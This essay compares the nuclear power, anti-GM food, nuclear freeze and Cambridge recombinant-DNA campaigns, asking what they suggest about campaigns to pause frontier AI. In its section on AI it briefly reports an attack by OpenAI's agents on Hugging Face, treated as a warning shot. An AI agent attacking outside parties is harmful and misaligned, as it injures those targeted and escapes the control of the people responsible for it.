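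Kitschelt's categories are not clear-cut. He calls West Germany closed, but Kolb ranks it among the most open of the countries he studied, and Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* says the country's official channels gave opponents the means to delay reactors. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because Kitschelt treats independent courts as a limit on the state's capacity, while Kolb treats them as giving challengers access to the state. Honda makes the more serious criticism that a fixed type of state can't explain why a movement within one country grows, shrinks or changes its tactics.

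Kolb tested a wider set of explanations on 18 countries. He estimated what share of its planned reactors each country had given up by the time of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The strength of the anti-nuclear movement made no significant difference on its own. Opponents did best where political parties disagreed about nuclear power, where the public disliked it, and where no reactors existed yet. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway saw only moderate protests, and none of them built a nuclear power station. The openness of the state mattered only in the other 14 countries, where opponents usually had to obstruct programmes that governments had already spent heavily on.

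Eighteen countries are too few to separate these causes, especially because parties tended to split in countries where voters were hostile. Protest may also have helped cause the splits. But the finding on strength is hard to reconcile with the idea that a movement wins simply by getting more people to protest.

### Was it protest, or cost and accidents?

Rising costs are the main rival explanation. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, and American power companies had already cancelled dozens of reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Kolb answers that protesters helped raise the costs. He cites a 1981 estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without delays from court orders and changing safety requirements. Regulators might have tightened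 some of those requirements anyway, so protest may not account for the whole difference.

Kitschelt thought other writers overrated the lawsuits, since no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But a power company that won in court could still lose money while it waited for the ruling. He also considered the theory that governments protected nuclear power because their countries lacked strong oil companies. The theory fits France, but West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries, and both retreated from nuclear power.

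Nuclear accidents made opposition more urgent but did not settle the outcome. After Three Mile Island, Swedish voters backed an eventual phase-out of nuclear power in a referendum. The winning option let power companies finish the reactors they were building, and Sweden still runs several reactors. France kept building reactors after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### How supermarkets turned against GM food

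Opponents of GM food could target companies in the supply chain between seed and shopper, whereas nuclear protesters had lacked such a target. Schurman and Munro's *Targeting capital* compares the British and American movements against GM food in the late 1990s. The two were similar, but the British one effectively closed the market for GM food and the American one had a negligible impact. The paper looks for the reason in the supply chain. Schurman's *Fighting "frankenfoods"* likewise names the industry's structure as a primary reason for the European movement's success.

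British shoppers had much more influence over supermarkets than over Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, which sold to farmers. Supermarkets could also drop GM ingredients and still sell much the same food. Friends of the Earth leafleted their customers and campaigned in the press. Charlie Harrison, an AI safety advocate who studied the GM campaign for lessons about pausing AI, reports in *Go Mobilize* (2023) that Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, gave up GM ingredients in March 1998 and other large chains followed by the spring of 1999.

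The pressure eventually reached the seed companies. FoodAnthropology's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a review of a book by Schurman and Munro, reports that Monsanto abandoned GM potatoes and wheat because food processors, restaurants and farmers feared losing customers. Some of those customers were in America, where the movement had seemed ineffective.

Campaigners also targeted regulators, who could refuse to allow GM crops. Several European governments banned GM crops that had already been approved in 1997, before any supermarket had acted. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more, which halted new approvals across the European Union for several years. Green parties were in power in some of these countries, usually as junior coalition partners. By 2018 European farmers grew roughly 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

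Mad cow disease is the usual rival explanation. In March 1996, the month the first GM crops reached Europe, the British government admitted that the cattle disease had probably infected people. The disease was unrelated to genetic modification, but it gave people a reason to distrust officials who told them food was safe. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM products rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) points out that the movement began in the United States decades earlier, so the scare can't have created it. The scare probably did make Europeans more willing to listen. America had neither the scare nor the same kind of retailers, so comparing it with Europe can't show which mattered more.

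Activists also destroyed GM crops in test fields, and one British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison counts this decline as a success for direct action, but companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer get approved.

### A million people and no freeze

The nuclear freeze was the largest of the four campaigns and the closest to a conditional pause. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop building up their nuclear arsenals, with each able to check that the other had stopped.

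On 12 June 1982, by most estimates, between 750,000 and a million people rallied against nuclear weapons in New York's Central Park. That autumn ten states voted on a proposed nuclear weapons freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. None of these votes could bind President Reagan, who opposed a freeze. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate voted it down. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze.

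The two countries never froze their arsenals, but they agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles and in 1991 to cut long-range weapons. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives protest much of the credit for the turn to disarmament. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest helped bring Reagan into talks on long-range weapons in 1982. Others credit Reagan's horror of nuclear war, the American military build-up, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

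The dates rule out some of the larger claims for the June 1982 rally. Reagan told opponents of nuclear war "I'm with you" that April and proposed the talks in May, so the rally caused neither, although the movement behind it had been growing for two years. The movement hadn't won him over either, since he was still claiming in November that foreign agents had helped to stir it up.

A private remark by Reagan is better evidence. George Shultz, his secretary of state, recalled him saying in 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan was evidently thinking about public pressure. The movement probably made him keener to negotiate, but he could not reach an agreement until the Soviet Union had a leader who was willing to sign one.

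### Cambridge stops to think

In the early 1970s scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, but held back because he feared the altered bacteria might spread to people. In 1975 he organised a conference at Asilomar in California, where about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors proposed voluntary safety guidelines, according to the Sentience Institute.

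The following year Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Several of its biologists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. On 7 July 1976 the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on experiments in the two highest of four risk classes, and later extended it. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complied.

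A panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, then spent months hearing evidence. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter safeguards than the federal government required, including oversight by a city committee. The council put the safeguards into law in February and banned the most dangerous class of experiments in the city. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

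Vellucci had been feuding with Harvard for years, which may explain his enthusiasm for the hearings. Federal guidelines came out on the day of the first hearing, so researchers would have faced some restrictions anyway. But the guidelines allowed the experiments, so only the council's vote can explain the halt. The panel's verdict gives reason to doubt that a citizens' assembly would stop AI development.

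### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

The more successful campaigns had some combination of a target that could grant their demands, a stage at which the technology could be blocked, a visible accident, allies inside institutions, and a product that buyers could refuse. AI campaigners have most of these only in a weaker form.

Iceland's managers could change their own recipes, and Cambridge's councillors could halt experiments in their own city. An AI company's chief executive can also stop training, but rivals would carry on. It helps that an agreement among a handful of companies would cover most frontier training. The GM seed business was also concentrated, with three companies holding about half the market, and campaigners bypassed them by putting pressure on supermarkets. The nearest equivalent to a supermarket in AI is a cloud company that rents out computing power. But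 the largest cloud companies have invested billions in AI companies or train frontier models themselves, so they would lose far more by turning AI developers away than a supermarket does by changing its soya supplier.

Reactors and GM crops needed official approval before anyone could use them, whereas training an AI model needs none. Delay is also less useful to opponents of AI because the technology progresses quickly. A reactor took years to build, often with borrowed money, so two years in court could ruin the project. An AI company can train a model, sell it and replace it before a lawsuit over it reaches trial.

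Kolb found that it is easier to keep a technology out than to remove it. This seems to favour a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, but campaigners might struggle to say when it had arrived. Danish politicians could easily tell whether a country had nuclear reactors. If companies ever reach superintelligence, they will probably do so by improving models that they already sell and have spent vast sums on.

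Harrison distinguishes a warning shot, which reveals that a technology could do great harm, from a trigger event, which prompts people to protest whether or not it reveals anything. Three Mile Island was both. He counts the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, as a trigger event for the GM campaign, although it harmed nobody. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a warning shot, but it hardly changed the polls or the size of the marches, perhaps because nobody was hurt. It did help change Dario Amodei's mind about slowing down. An accident may therefore affect AI companies through their leaders even when the public takes little notice.

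AI campaigners are better placed to find allies than most of their predecessors were. Anti-GM protesters had no allies inside Monsanto, as Harrison notes, whereas many employees of AI companies share the campaigners' worries. But someone who takes the danger seriously may still oppose a pause. A politician who expects powerful AI soon, for example, may be especially afraid that China will get it first. In the nuclear power disputes, by contrast, dissenting politicians often wanted to stop or delay the reactors.

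AI is much harder to refuse than GM food, which offered shoppers almost nothing that ordinary food didn't. Many people use AI every day, although some marchers Transformer interviewed in London doubted that most people needed AI tools, and gave making memes as an example of their use. Because AI is so widely used, a pause on new models is easier to defend than a boycott, since it would leave existing models alone. Harrison adds that many models are free and that AI is part of too many other products to avoid. He also argued in 2023 that AI companies were not working for short-term profit, pointing to OpenAI's $540 million loss the year before. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has public shareholders.

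The comparison with GM food and nuclear power fails most clearly on international rivalry. Europeans could refuse GM crops while Americans grew them, and Denmark didn't need France's cooperation to do without reactors. If the danger is loss of control of AI, a country that stops developing it alone is still exposed to what others build. The nuclear freeze campaign faced the same problem, and it is the least encouraging precedent. It drew a million people to a rally in New York and won most of the state ballots, yet the first treaty came five years after the rally. Missiles were also easier to count than the small-scale experiments that now help AI companies improve their models.

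### What advocates and sceptics can fairly conclude

Harrison concludes that protests could make more people worry about extinction from AI, but that a pause would be hard to win soon because campaigners lacked political allies. He based this on 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops, a survey of six historians and about ten hours on social movements in general. His view that AI companies were lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had was reasonable in 2023, but it is doubtful after the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. Campaigners also have many more political allies now, though most of these allies want regulation, not a pause.

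His strongest point is that large marches aren't always necessary. He found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, and Kolb's results for nuclear power suggest the same. But this doesn't show that small marches are enough. The British campaign could put pressure on supermarkets and the Danish one had divided politicians, while similar efforts elsewhere failed without these advantages.

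Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, is sceptical in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) that opposition can stop a technology from spreading. He looks mainly at technologies used across the whole economy, such as printing and electricity, and concludes that "proliferation is the default". His evidence gives good reason to doubt that AI can be suppressed everywhere for ever, but less reason to rule out a pause of a few years, since he also describes rulers who kept out foreign technologies for generations. GM crops support both conclusions. Protesters kept them out of most of Europe for decades, while American farmers planted them on tens of millions of hectares.

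Both sides have also picked examples that suit them. AI campaigners looking for encouragement have reason to cite campaigns that won, and sceptics can just as easily cite technologies that spread. Kolb complains that researchers, too, have mostly studied strong or successful movements, which makes it hard to tell what the winners did differently from the losers. A fairer test would list every technology that attracted organised opposition and count how many of the campaigns won anything.

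Even if every campaign had succeeded, that wouldn't show that the protesters were right. Scientific academies have found no evidence that the GM foods on sale are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones, and countries that gave up nuclear reactors often burned more coal instead. Harrison thinks the concerns about AI are more credible than those about GM food were.
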